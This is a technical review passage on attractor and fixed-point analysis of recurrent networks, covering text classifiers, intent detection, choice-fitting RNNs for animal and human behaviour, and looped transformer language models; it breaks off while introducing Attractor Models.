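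After any text of up to L words, the network's state lies within a triangle whose corners are the states reached after L evidence words for a single class. The lines where two classes tie for first place divide the triangle into three regions. These lines are readout thresholds too, because a state on either side stays where it is when neutral words follow.

The trained networks closely matched this picture. In a GRU trained on the three-class toy language, two dimensions accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the state, and the states filled an equilateral triangle with the readout vectors pointing at its corners. In networks trained on three classes of news articles, the states formed a less regular triangle. In both cases, a triangular sheet of slow points, with two slow directions, lay near the states.

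For N classes, the same argument gives N − 1 numbers and a *simplex*, the generalization of a line segment, triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. With two classes, the simplex is the line that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. Aitken and colleagues confirmed that there are N − 1 dimensions in the toy language for up to ten classes.

### When the labels are related

The argument assumes that the classes are unrelated and that a text belongs to exactly one of them. Star ratings violate the first assumption because they are ordered. Five unrelated classes would need four dimensions, but networks that predicted one to five stars used only two, which corresponded roughly to how positive and how intense a word is. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars.

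Emotion labels violate the second assumption, since a comment can express both admiration and approval. The network must decide yes or no for each label separately, so total evidence matters as well as relative evidence, and N labels need N dimensions. With two labels, the slow points formed a square, whereas a two-class network would have a line. With three labels on artificial data, they formed a cube. With three real emotions, however, they lay mostly in two dimensions, which Aitken and colleagues suspect was because few comments had more than one label.

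Correlations between classes have a similar effect when training penalises large weights. Networks trained on four classes of news normally arranged them in a tetrahedron, but a strong penalty flattened it into a square. Sports was opposite business in 26 of 30 networks and opposite science and technology in the other four. Those were the two classes whose words counted most strongly against sports in a bag-of-words model, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.61 respectively. One can therefore partly predict the shape from word counts.

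### Intent detection

A voice assistant has to identify the intent of a request, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to do this on two datasets. SNIPS has seven intents of nearly equal frequency. ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, has 26 intents, but one of them, asking about flights, accounts for 73.7% of the sentences.

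On SNIPS, which has seven classes, the networks often used fewer than the expected six dimensions, typically four or five, and the number depended on the type and size of the network. Keeping all the relative scores takes six numbers, but identifying the highest-scoring class can take fewer. For example, two dimensions would be enough if the seven readout vectors had equal length and were spaced evenly around a circle, because each class would then have the highest score in its own sector of the plane.

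The final states formed seven compact clusters, one per intent, and each readout vector pointed almost exactly at the centre of its cluster. It is tempting to think of each cluster as surrounding an attractor, and Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that attractors can be seen as the centres of the regions that represent intents. Their own counts don't support a one-to-one match. With zero input, the four networks they list had only three to five stable points for seven intents:

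| Network | Units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Unless the search missed several attractors, some intents must share a basin, and only the readout can distinguish them. The sum check for missing fixed points also works for a GRU because its state can't leave a bounded region. For the 16-unit GRU, the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as expected for a complete list. For the 10-unit GRU, it is 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, so that list probably lacks at least one point or includes a slow point that isn't fixed.

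These networks don't seem to have a smooth sheet of slow points either. Searches from more than 25,000 starting states found only a handful of points. This may be because the requests are short, so training does little to make the network hold an intermediate position for long.

On ATIS, the researchers trained a GRU with 64 units and evaluated it on the 16 intents found in both the training and test data. Nine dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, compared with the expected 15. Common intents had separate clusters, while most rare ones overlapped in one dense region. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but answering "flight" every time would already be right on 71% of the test sentences. The network misclassified all six sentences about meals.

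Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of failure. The final states of an intent may not form their own cluster, or the readout vector may not point at the cluster. Requests for flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout vector was poorly aligned with it (cosine 0.57), and the network recognised only two of eight. Questions about aircraft overlapped with other intents, but with a well-aligned readout vector (0.91) the network still classified most of them correctly. Retraining only the readout would test whether poor alignment caused the failures on flight numbers. If it did, the network should recognise more of these requests without any change to its dynamics.

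The evidence that imbalance caused these distortions is suggestive at best, because ATIS also has more intents than SNIPS, and the network trained on it was larger and trained differently. Rarity alone doesn't predict failure. Questions about capacity had 16 training examples and an F1-score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.86, while questions about distance had 20 examples and scored 0.33. Many intents also have very few test examples. A cleaner experiment would remove examples from some SNIPS intents and keep everything else the same.

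### An exact line is fragile

The main objection to the line-attractor account is the one already raised for the context-dependent task: almost any change of weights destroys an exact line of fixed points. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(1 − w·x₂, 0)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(1 − w·x₁, 0)

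When w is exactly 1, every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens at other values. As long as neither maximum is zero, the difference d = x₁ − x₂ follows

dd/dt = (w − 1)·d

At w = 1.01, d grows by about 1% per unit of time, and the segment has an attractor at each end and a saddle in the middle, as in a two-choice network. At w = 0.99, d shrinks and the only attractor is in the middle. Nothing in training forces w to be exactly 1, so a trained network should normally have a few isolated attractors instead of the line the account describes.

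Ságodi and colleagues reply that the line is still useful after it loses its fixed points. In the example, the state still approaches the segment at a rate of about 2 but moves along it at a rate of only 0.01. A stored value of 0.2 becomes 0.24 after 20 time units if w is 1.01, and 0.16 if w is 0.99. After 1,000 time units, the first value has reached the end of the segment and the second is practically zero. The two networks have different attractors, but both still store a graded value over 20 time units.

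They apply a general theorem to show that this is typical. If states approach a bounded line, ring or sheet of fixed points at a rate clearly above zero, a small enough change to the dynamics displaces it slightly. The displaced version still attracts nearby states, and they drift slowly along it. The average memory error after time t is at most t times the highest drift speed. For a 175-word review, drift below about 0.03% of the line's length per word guarantees an average error of at most 5% of that length.

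They also trained several types of network to keep track of an angle for 256 steps. Most of the networks had a ring on which stable points and saddles alternated, and the number of these points varied widely. Networks with similar errors after 256 steps could have very different long-run errors, which were larger in networks with fewer fixed points. If text classifiers behave the same way, two networks could judge reviews equally well and for the same reasons while having different numbers of attractors.

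That evidence comes from networks trained with added noise to remember angles, but there is also some from the text networks. In one GRU trained on news, Aitken and colleagues measured the speed of the state across the triangle with no input. It was low enough that a state would drift by less than 0.1 over an average article of 35 words. The speed was lowest near the corners, where one would expect attractors if the sheet had broken up. They could not determine whether any of the points were exactly fixed.

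The reply holds only for texts about as long as those the network was trained on. With a relaxation time of 1,000 words, the first word of a 5,000-word review would keep less than 1% of its effect by the end.

Drift can also change the classification if the threshold and the separatrix are in different places. With w = 1.01, the separatrix is at d = 0. If the threshold is at d = 0.3, a state at 0.25 drifts across it after about 18 time units without new evidence. Only states between the separatrix and the threshold can cross this way. If the two coincide, drift moves the state further from the threshold and never reverses the classification.

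### Testing with neutral input

One can test whether a network accumulates evidence or settles into basins by withholding further evidence and checking whether intermediate states persist. According to *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, a key signature of a continuous attractor is activity that stays at various levels through a delay. For a text classifier, the test is to interrupt many texts at different points, record the readout, and record it again after neutral input.

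Plotting the later value against the earlier one distinguishes an accumulator from a network that has two basins or one that forgets. An accumulator gives a straight line with a slope near 1. With two basins, the later values gather at two levels, so the plot is a step. If the network forgets, the later values all converge on one level. The interrupted texts have to include mixed ones, because clearly positive and clearly negative texts would form two groups even in an accumulator.

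A network's state also stops moving when it reaches an attractor, so stopping alone doesn't show that the network accumulates evidence. The zero-input runs by Maheswaranathan and colleagues support accumulation only when combined with the 500 slow points, which show that the state can come to rest in many different places.

The result depends on how long the neutral input lasts. In the two-unit example with w = 1.01, differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.12, 0.24 and 0.49 after 20 time units, which looks like accumulation. After 500 time units, all three have reached the same end of the segment. An analysis meant to explain decisions about real texts should use a neutral input that lasts about as long as a text does.

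A zero vector as the neutral input matches the map used for the fixed-point search, but a network never receives it in an ordinary sentence, so one should repeat the test with strings of words that barely affect the classification. The first measurement should wait about ten steps after the interruption. Otherwise a recent "not" or "extremely" may still be holding the state off the line, and the state's return to the line could look like settling.

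## Reading strategies from networks trained on sequences of choices

Unlike a text classifier, which gives one verdict per text, an animal in a learning experiment makes hundreds of choices in a row, and each depends on how the earlier ones turned out. Researchers can train a recurrent network to predict these choices. On every trial, the network receives the last choice and its outcome and returns a probability for each option. Researchers then have to use the map of attractors and basins to explain a policy that is visible only over many trials, such as repeating a rewarded choice or switching after losses.

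In the simplest experiments, the network chooses between two options, A and B, and each choice is either rewarded or not. The network therefore receives only four inputs: A rewarded, A unrewarded, B rewarded and B unrewarded. Each input has its own frozen-input map, and the network switches among the four maps from trial to trial. An attractor of one map is the preference the network would reach if the same choice and outcome were repeated on every trial.

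### Preference and its change

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, draw these maps without referring to the network's units. They take the network's preference as the state:

L = ln(P(A)/P(B))

L, the log-odds of choosing A, is 0 when both options are equally likely and 2 when A has a probability of 88%. The plot has one point per trial, with L on the horizontal axis, ΔL, its change by the next trial, on the vertical axis, and one colour per input. In a network with one unit, L determines the whole state, so the points of each colour lie on a curve.

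The preference stops changing where the curve crosses zero. Since the next preference is L + ΔL, the slope of the map is 1 plus the slope of the curve, and a crossing is an attractor if the curve's slope there lies between −2 and 0. Elsewhere, the height of the curve shows how far one outcome moves the preference. (L = 0 is a readout threshold, like the one in a text classifier. The choice itself is a random draw, so an unlikely choice doesn't require the state to cross anything.)

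The simplest learning rule keeps a value V for an option and moves it part of the way towards each reward r:

V → V + 0.3(r − V)

If r is always 1, a value of 0 rises to 0.3, 0.51, 0.657 and on towards 1. The change on each trial, 0.3(1 − V), is a straight line that crosses zero only at V = 1. The map has a slope of 0.7 everywhere, so the difference between any two starting values shrinks to 3% of its original size within ten trials. Under constant reward, the rule therefore has one attractor, at r, and can't produce two habits. For two habits to exist under the same input, the change would have to cross zero three times, as it does for the tanh unit with self-connection 2.

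An agent can still develop either of two habits, because its choice is part of the input. Suppose V is now the preference for A over B, and r is 1 after a rewarded A, −1 after a rewarded B and 0 after no reward. The map for each value of r has one attractor, at V = r. If both options are always rewarded and the agent always takes the one it prefers, V approaches 1 from any start above 0, because the agent keeps choosing A, and approaches −1 from any start below 0. The loop of choice and outcome therefore has two attractors and a separatrix at 0, although each map has only one attractor and no separatrix.

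Because choices are random, these habits eventually end, but they can last for many trials. If the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−6V)), an agent at V = 1 picks B on about one trial in 400. That choice lowers V only to 0.4, where the agent still picks A 92% of the time. A long-lasting habit is therefore not evidence that any single map has two attractors.

### What known strategies look like

The value rule belongs to *model-free reinforcement learning*, which credits a reward directly to the choice before it. A common rival is a Bayesian agent, which infers which option is currently better. Suppose one of two options, A and B, is rewarded with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and these probabilities swap without warning. The agent holds a belief b that A is the better option. A reward for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3. An unrewarded choice of B multiplies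 them by the same factor, because B goes unrewarded 70% of the time if it is the worse option and 30% if it is the better one. The four curves therefore merge into two.

After each outcome the agent also allows for a possible swap. With a swap probability of 5%, b settles at about 0.916 if the evidence always favours A and at 0.084 if it always favours B. Indifference is not an attractor. A reward for A raises b by 0.18 from 0.5 but by only 0.125 from 0.084, because contrary evidence shifts a firm belief less than an uncertain one. In the value rule, by contrast, the same reward has a larger effect when it is unexpected, raising V by 0.6 from −1 but by only 0.3 from 0.

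### Fitting tiny networks

Ji-An and colleagues fitted small networks to individual animals and people in six tasks. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs):

| Task | Subjects | Trials | Network size that predicted well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys; 10 mice | 15,500; 67,009 | 2 units |
| Two-stage | 4 rats; 10 mice | 33,957; 133,974 | 2 units |
| Two-stage with changing transitions | 17 mice | 230,237 | 4 units |
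| Reversal learning with three options | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 units |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 units |
| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5–20 units |

In reversal learning, the better option changes without warning. In the animals' two-stage task, each choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and the places differ in how often they give a reward. An animal that knows which place each choice usually leads to therefore has a reason to switch when it is rewarded after a rare transition.

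Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models in the animal tasks and more than ten in the human ones. In every task, a network with a given number of units predicted choices better than any classical model with the same number of variables. They acknowledge that some of the gains were "numerically modest", though statistically significant.

A network of one or two units carries the same number of variables from trial to trial as the classical models it is compared with, but it can update them in many more ways. It has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the classical models have between 2 and 10. Every model was therefore scored on trials used neither to fit it nor to choose its settings, a procedure called nested cross-validation.

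Because of this flexibility, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the classical models, and people rarely complete that many. For the human data, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a 20-unit "teacher" network on all the participants, then trained a small "student" network for each person to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. In a test on one mouse, a student needed 350 trials to beat the best classical model, while a network trained only on that mouse's data needed 3,000. However, because the teacher learned from everyone, a student's map partly reflects the whole group.

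### Strategies that the plots revealed

For one of the monkeys, the curves of a one-unit network mostly resembled those of the value rule. The network showed three effects that a Bayesian agent would not. Missed rewards moved the preference towards an attractor at indifference, unexpected rewards moved it a long way, and a missed reward for one option had a different effect from a reward for the other.

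The curves also differed from the value rule in three ways. First, they were bent, so the learning rate, −ΔL/(L − L\*), where L\* is the attractor, varied with the preference. Under the value rule, this rate is always 0.3. Second, the two curves for missed rewards diverged at strong preferences, so the monkey's tendency to repeat a choice depended on how strongly it already preferred one option. Third, rewards for the two options led to attractors at unequal distances from 0, a bias that appeared only after rewards.

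In tasks with more inputs, Ji-An and colleagues summarize each curve by the value of its attractor divided by the largest attractor value, which they call a *preference setpoint*. An animal's preference would settle there only if the same outcome kept repeating, which doesn't happen indefinitely, so a setpoint is mainly useful for showing the direction in which a single outcome moves the preference.

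For the rats in the two-stage task, the setpoint after a reward that followed a rare transition was close to 0, so such a reward made the rats indifferent. A model-free agent would repeat the choice, while an agent that uses the layout would switch. In principle, a mixture of the two strategies could cancel out (with the example's 80% common transitions, the switching strategy would need a weight of 0.625), but Ji-An and colleagues report that none of the classical models showed the effect. The effect also appeared in several mice, and animals that showed it more strongly tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.62.

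With two units, the preference no longer determines the whole state, so the arrows are plotted in a plane with one axis for each option's value. A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices showed an unexpected form of forgetting, in which a missed reward moved the chosen option's value towards the other option's value instead of towards zero.

Suppose an agent values option A at 0.8 and option B at 0.2, and A fails repeatedly. If each failure cuts A's value by 30%, the value falls to 0.192 after four failures, and the agent then prefers B. If each failure instead moves A's value 30% of the way to B's, it falls to 0.62, then 0.494, and approaches 0.2, so the agent approaches indifference but never prefers B.

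The map for a missed reward then has a line attractor, because every state with two equal values is fixed. All these states give the same choice probabilities, but they respond differently to the next reward. In the equation that Ji-An and colleagues derived from the network, a reward multiplies the chosen value by a constant and adds 1. With a constant of 0.7, a reward raises a value of 0.2 by 0.94 and a value of 2 by only 0.4. The position on the line therefore stores how much the next reward will change the preference.

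To check this reading, they added the new forgetting rule to a classical value model. The modified model predicted the monkey's choices better than models with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This supports the reading more strongly than the arrows alone, because the modified model has few parameters and its rule is explicit.

For larger networks, they fitted a linear equation to the changes from one trial to the next. In the human task with three options, an outcome changed the preference for every option, including those the person hadn't chosen. With four options, a reward sometimes lowered the values of the unchosen ones. Adding these rules to classical models again improved their predictions.

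Liu (2024) fitted disentangled recurrent networks, which are meant to yield readable strategies, to the choices of monkeys playing matching pennies against an opponent. The fitted strategies combined short-term moves that countered the opponent with lasting tendencies to repeat choices and follow rewards. All of these networks learned to predict choices, and training a network to earn rewards instead can produce a different map.

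### Attractor geometry in human exploration

When rewards vary in size, the network has many possible inputs, each with its own attractor. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) compares 641 people by the shape these attractors form. Each person played a series of games with two slot machines whose payouts varied around an average. In the first four trials of a game, the player only saw payouts, and then made either one or six free choices. A player with six choices left may benefit from trying the less familiar machine first.

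A teacher network was trained on all the players, and a two-unit student was trained for each player, with one unit per machine. Fixed points were then found by holding the choice and the reward constant. For each player, the fixed points found at different rewards formed a separate line for each machine.

Xiong and colleagues call these lines line attractors, but each point on them corresponds to a different reward. In the value models they use for comparison, holding the reward constant leaves a single fixed point. So unlike the line in a text classifier, this line doesn't store a graded quantity under one input.

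They interpret the angle between the two lines as a strategy. If a reward r for the left machine moves the two values towards (r, 0), and the same reward for the right machine moves them towards (0, r), the angle is 90° and the player values each machine separately. If the targets are (r, −r) and (−r, r), the angle is 180° and any evidence for one machine counts equally against the other. Targets of (r, −r/2) and (−r/2, r) give an angle of about 143°. The angles varied across players, and some were close to 90° and others close to 180°.

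The angle is less secure than it looks, because choices depend only on the difference between the values. Consider two agents:

- In the first, both values shrink to 70% on every trial, and the chosen one then gains 0.3r.
- In the second, both values also shrink to 70%, but the chosen one gains 0.15r and the other loses 0.15r.

In both agents, the chosen machine's lead over the other changes from D to 0.7D + 0.3r, so they make the same choices with the same probabilities in every possible game. But the first agent's angle is 90° and the second's is 180°. The angle is informative about a player only if the two values decay at different rates or interact in some other way that one variable can't capture. It would be useful to check whether the two-unit student predicts that player better than a one-unit student does. Xiong and colleagues report that both sizes did better than the best classical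 models, but that comparison doesn't show whether the second unit improves the predictions.

Their other measure avoids this problem because it uses the difference between the two values at the fixed point, which does affect choices. They calculate this difference for each reward and plot it as a curve, which shows how much a player cares about different payouts. If the curve crosses zero at 50 points, a payout of 60 favours choosing the same machine again and a payout of 40 favours the other. A steeper curve means the player is more sensitive to rewards. The curves varied widely, and some resembled those of prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

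Both measures describe how players learn from payouts. Xiong and colleagues don't compare the geometry in short and long games, so we don't yet know which part of the map makes people explore more when they have more choices left.

### Discrete behaviour without an attractor for each state

Animals often seem to switch between distinct modes, such as exploring and resting. Researchers describe this with a *hidden Markov model*, which jumps at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the observable outputs. A recurrent network could naturally imitate such a model with one attractor per hidden state and noise that occasionally pushes the network's state across a separatrix.

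Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to do this and found a different mechanism. Their simplest target had two states, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state produced the first of three outputs 99% of the time, and the other produced the third equally often. The networks they analysed had 150 rectified linear units and received only 100 channels of random noise as input. Because the target was random, training compared the distribution of the networks' output sequences with the target's instead of matching sequences step by step.

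Every run converged to the same fixed point when the noise was switched off. With noise, the state moved in one direction around a closed loop, lingering in two slow regions, one for each of the common outputs, and passing quickly between them. Torre and colleagues measured the average number of steps before the most likely output changed, which was more than eight in the slow regions and fewer than two in the fast passages. The "kick-zones", where the state begins to be pushed away from the slow region, lay between the slow regions and the fast passages.

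To find where noise matters, 30 runs were started from the same state, each with different noise. When that state was in a slow region, the runs spread out and only some left the region. When it was in a fast passage, the runs stayed together. Noise therefore determines when a switch begins but has little effect on the rest of it.

They traced the switches to six units, in two groups of three, that are off in the slow regions and turn on as a switch begins. About 70 other units form two larger groups that accumulate the noise and drive these six. Interventions gave good evidence that the noise and these units drive the switches. Silencing the six units, or removing the noise to the larger groups, kept the state in its slow region. Doubling the six units' activity made the state overshoot the next slow region. The same manipulations on other units left the switching intact.

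The absence of separate attractors is harder to interpret. The published equation has no constant terms, so without noise, doubling a state doubles the next state. If any state other than zero were fixed, half of it and twice it would also be fixed, so it could not be an isolated attractor. Networks that obey this equation therefore can't have one point attractor per hidden state, however they are trained. But the equation also implies that the loop's radius grows with the standard deviation of the noise, whereas Torre and colleagues report that it grows with the variance, so the networks they ran may have had constant terms. Repeating the experiment with explicit constant terms would show whether training still produces the loop when separate attractors are possible.

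One could also measure how long the network stays in each region. The hidden Markov model has a 5% chance of leaving a state at every step, so its stays last 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 19.5. Stays are likely to be more regular if the network moves around a loop, and Torre and colleagues call the switching "quasi-periodic". Most of their measures of success, such as how often one output follows another, would not reveal the difference. A network that switched exactly every 20 steps would change outputs at about the same rate.

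For chains with up to five hidden states, the networks produced the intermediate output probabilities through the angle between the readout and the loop, without adding more slow regions. With three states, any of which could follow any other, they formed several loops. The number of slow regions and the number of attractors are therefore poor guides to the number of hidden states in the behaviour.

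### A map that changes during learning

All these fits keep the weights constant, so they can represent an animal's learning only as movement of the state. *Reconstructing Neural Dynamics Underlying Cognitive Flexibility Using Parameter-Evolving RNNs* (Thurm, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Heidelberg, lets the weights change from trial to trial but penalizes large jumps. Thurm fitted the model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of six rats and used their choices to interpret the result.

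The rats first followed a visual rule, pressing the lever under the light. Once 80% of a rat's choices over 20 trials were correct, the rule changed without a signal, and only the lever on one side was correct, wherever the light appeared. Correct presses earned a reward 80% of the time and incorrect ones 20%.

Thurm found the stable states for each rule by holding the weights and the cue constant and running the model for a long time. Under the visual rule, each cue led to a region of states that a decoder classified as a choice of the cue's side. After the rule changed, the region for the cue on the now incorrect side moved towards the other choice, but the other region didn't move significantly.

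In the fitted models, learning moves the attractors. The models gave no sign that the two rules were two basins of one fixed map and that learning moved the network from one basin to the other. Without a cue, all runs under a given rule ended in the same resting region. Thurm also combined the starting states from one rule with the weights from the other. Exchanging the weights clearly changed the simulated choices, whereas exchanging the starting states had almost no effect.

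The change was abrupt, even though the penalty favours gradual changes, and it came before the rats' behaviour changed. Sudden changes in the simulated activity coincided almost perfectly with those in the recordings (R² = 0.98), so their timing isn't just a product of the model.

There are two reasons for caution about the missing second basin. One of Thurm's criteria for a valid fit was that activity without input should not settle at isolated fixed points, which are physiologically implausible. This would exclude the simplest version of the two-basin account in advance. The result may also depend on how the model represents the cue. In a test on artificial networks with known attractors, one network had received its cue as a brief pulse, but Thurm fitted it as if the cue had stayed on. The fitted model had one fixed point under the visual rule, while the original network had three. For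 the version of the task that required memory, the error in predicted behaviour hardly changed when the attractors were wrong.

### What a good fit leaves open

That test shows that two maps can predict behaviour about equally well and still have different numbers of attractors. The same problem affects fits to neural activity. Jamkhandi and colleagues point out that many weight matrices can reproduce the same recordings, and they narrow the choice by restricting the weights to low rank. With this restriction, their method recovered the central fixed point and the ring that Driscoll and colleagues had found in a network trained on many tasks.

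A fitted network may also have attractors in places the data never reach. In Thurm's models, the activity never reached the regions for the two cues within the rats' reaction times, and the regions only influenced its direction. In a task where the better option is rewarded 70% of the time, the probability that ten choices of it in a row are all rewarded is about 3%, so the data provide little evidence about the preference that endless rewards would produce. Two networks can behave the same at every preference the animal had and differently beyond that range, where only one has a second attractor. Ji-An and colleagues reduce this risk by plotting a point for each real trial, which shows where data support the curve.

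Testing on held-out trials guards against fitting noise, but it can't distinguish maps that differ only in unvisited states, because the held-out trials cover the same range of states as the training trials. For the human data, the held-out trials were scattered among the training trials of the same session. An experiment could extend the range, for example by rewarding either choice on every trial for a while.

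The other remedy is to simulate agents with a known strategy, fit networks to their choices and check whether the networks recover the known map. Ji-An and colleagues did this with model-free and Bayesian agents. The networks predicted choices as well as the true models, and the best network had the same number of variables as the agent. They also trained a separate network to distinguish choice sequences generated by models with a newly found feature from those generated by models without it, then applied it to the animals' real choices.

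Recovery tests only cover the kinds of agents one simulates. The value rule and the Bayesian agent both have a single attractor per input, so recovering them doesn't show that the method would detect a second one. It might miss one, because a second attractor usually requires a strong self-connection, and the training penalised large recurrent weights. Ji-An and colleagues also caution that the GRU's equations may limit the dynamics that very small networks can express. Before concluding that an animal has no second attractor, one should therefore simulate an agent with two, using the same number of trials and the same rewards, and check that the fitted network recovers both.

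## Settling and basins in looped reasoning models

Most of the networks so far read a new input at every step. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, receives the whole text at once. It keeps one vector for each *token* (a word or part of a word) and passes these vectors through a stack of different layers, where each token can also draw on the tokens before it. A *looped transformer* sends the vectors through the same block of layers again and again, so it is recurrent in depth. If x is the prompt and z the state, each loop computes

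z(r+1) = F(z(r); x)

The prompt is the same in every loop, so the frozen-input map is the map the model runs. An analyst doesn't have to pick a typical input value, as they would if the input were noisy evidence. Each prompt has its own map, with its own attractors and basins, so adding a token creates a new map.

These maps are harder to study for two reasons. First, the state covers all the tokens, so a prompt of 100 tokens with 2,048 numbers per token has a state of 204,800 numbers. In a language model, though, each token's update depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so a disturbance to one token never affects earlier ones. The eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian are therefore those of each token's own block, and one can check stability token by token. Second, the loop usually stops after a set number of passes, sometimes as few as four, whether or not the state has settled.

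### Reading the prompt once or in every loop

Some looped models read the prompt again in every loop, while others read it only at the start. In the second kind, F is the same for every prompt, and the prompt sets only the starting state. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that for almost all weights such a model has only isolated fixed points, for much the same reason that an exact line of fixed points is fragile. These fixed points are the same for every prompt, so if the model settles at one, the prompt can only determine which one, by determining the basin in which the model starts.

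The single tanh unit with self-connection 2 shows the difference. If the prompt sets only the starting value of x, the unit always ends at +0.9575 or −0.9575 (or at 0, if it starts exactly there). If the prompt is instead the held input u, the upper attractor is at 0.973 for u = 0.2 and at 0.986 for u = 0.5, so the final state can vary continuously with the prompt.

Choosing a basin is also hard to learn, because settling at an attractor removes both the training signal and the differences between starting states. Labovich found that models without re-reading scored 0% on a task that trained them on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. They did better on Sudoku and chess, where problem size doesn't change. Labovich's explanation is that a longer input changes the dimension of the state, and therefore the set of fixed points, so the basins learned in training are of little use.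 However, the proof concerns fixed points, and a model that stops after four loops could still carry graded information in slow points.

### How often language models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops on 256 grade-school maths problems with their solutions. They treated the state after loop 128 as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it.

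| Model | Typical loops in training | Re-reads the prompt | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama (an ordinary model converted to loop) | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | Yes |

Three of the models came close to their final state within a few loops, but Ouro kept drifting even though its steps became small. Small steps alone therefore do not show that a state has settled. For example, if the step at loop r has length 1/r and always points in the same direction, every step after loop 128 is shorter than 0.008, but the state still moves by about 0.69 over the next 128 loops.

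Blayney and colleagues call the states that the three models reach *cyclic fixed points*. Suppose a loop has two layers, the first turning x into 0.5x + 3 and the second subtracting 1. The whole loop turns x into 0.5x + 2, which has an attractor at 4. There, the first layer changes 4 to 5 and the second changes 5 back to 4 on every pass, so each layer's output has settled, but at a different value. The update map covers the whole loop and leaves the state at 4 unchanged, so this isn't a cycle like the alternation of the tanh unit with self-connection −2. Once a model reaches a cyclic fixed point, each layer also repeats the same pattern of attention between tokens, and further loops add nothing.

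In Huginn, about 0.02% of all tokens in the test set of maths problems failed to reach a fixed point; some oscillated and others drifted. A long system prompt that gave the model a persona raised the figure to 0.14%, while padding of the same length raised it to 0.05%. In the retrofitted Llama, the figure was 0.00% in every condition.

The researchers set the thresholds behind these percentages by eye and warn that the absolute values vary a lot with the thresholds chosen. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the final state in at least 90% of the loops. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so a token that circled within that angle forever would also count. The safer conclusion is that nearly all tokens stay in a small region. Tokens that did not settle were rare, but with the persona prompt, 2.8% of the problems contained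 at least one.

Re-reading the prompt seems to be a large part of why these models settle. In randomly initialised models, every design without it was unstable, and most designs with it reached a fixed point, though Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers did not. Blayney and colleagues varied stability more directly by training small versions of Parcae in which one number, ρ, sets how much of the old state carries over to the next loop. With ρ = 0.25, predictions stayed consistent far beyond the 16 loops used in training, but with ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

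### Tokens that settle at different times

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, found that tokens in Huginn settle in almost no left-to-right order, even though later tokens depend on earlier ones. They counted a token as settled once the change in its vector fell below 2% per loop and stayed there for the rest of the run. Tokens in the same text settled at different depths, some before tokens that came earlier, and the rank correlation between settling depth and position was only 0.14.

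For any one token, the earlier tokens are an input that keeps changing until they settle, so the token's map stops changing only in the limit. According to the same work, this doesn't affect the token's final state if its own update always shrinks differences between states by at least a fixed proportion. The token then reaches the same fixed point whether the earlier tokens are still settling or already have their final values. A token with two attractors doesn't meet this condition, and the order in which the earlier tokens settle could decide which attractor it reaches.

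The 2% criterion can also count a token as settled too early. If each step is 10% shorter than the last and points the same way, a token whose vector has just changed by 2% of its length will still move by about another 18%.

The researchers also tested for settling by letting each token read only the final versions of earlier tokens, which should make little difference in a model that settles. They tried this on a model with 1.6 billion parameters that had always been trained at the same number of loops, with the error signal passing back through all of them. Its score on maths problems fell from 50.6% to 21.2%. In a related comparison at five loops, passing the signal back through only the last two was enough to limit the rise in *perplexity* (a measure of prediction error) to at most 3%, compared with 21% when the signal passed back through all five. A model can therefore learn to predict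 well at its fifth loop without having a fixed point there.

### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, took the finding that most tokens settle as a reason to compute the fixed point directly. Their Attractor Models have two parts. An ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y₀ for each token, and a smaller module T then looks for a state y that satisfies

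y = T(y, y₀)

The search starts at y₀ and stops when applying T again would change y by less than a set fraction of y's length, or after a maximum number of steps.

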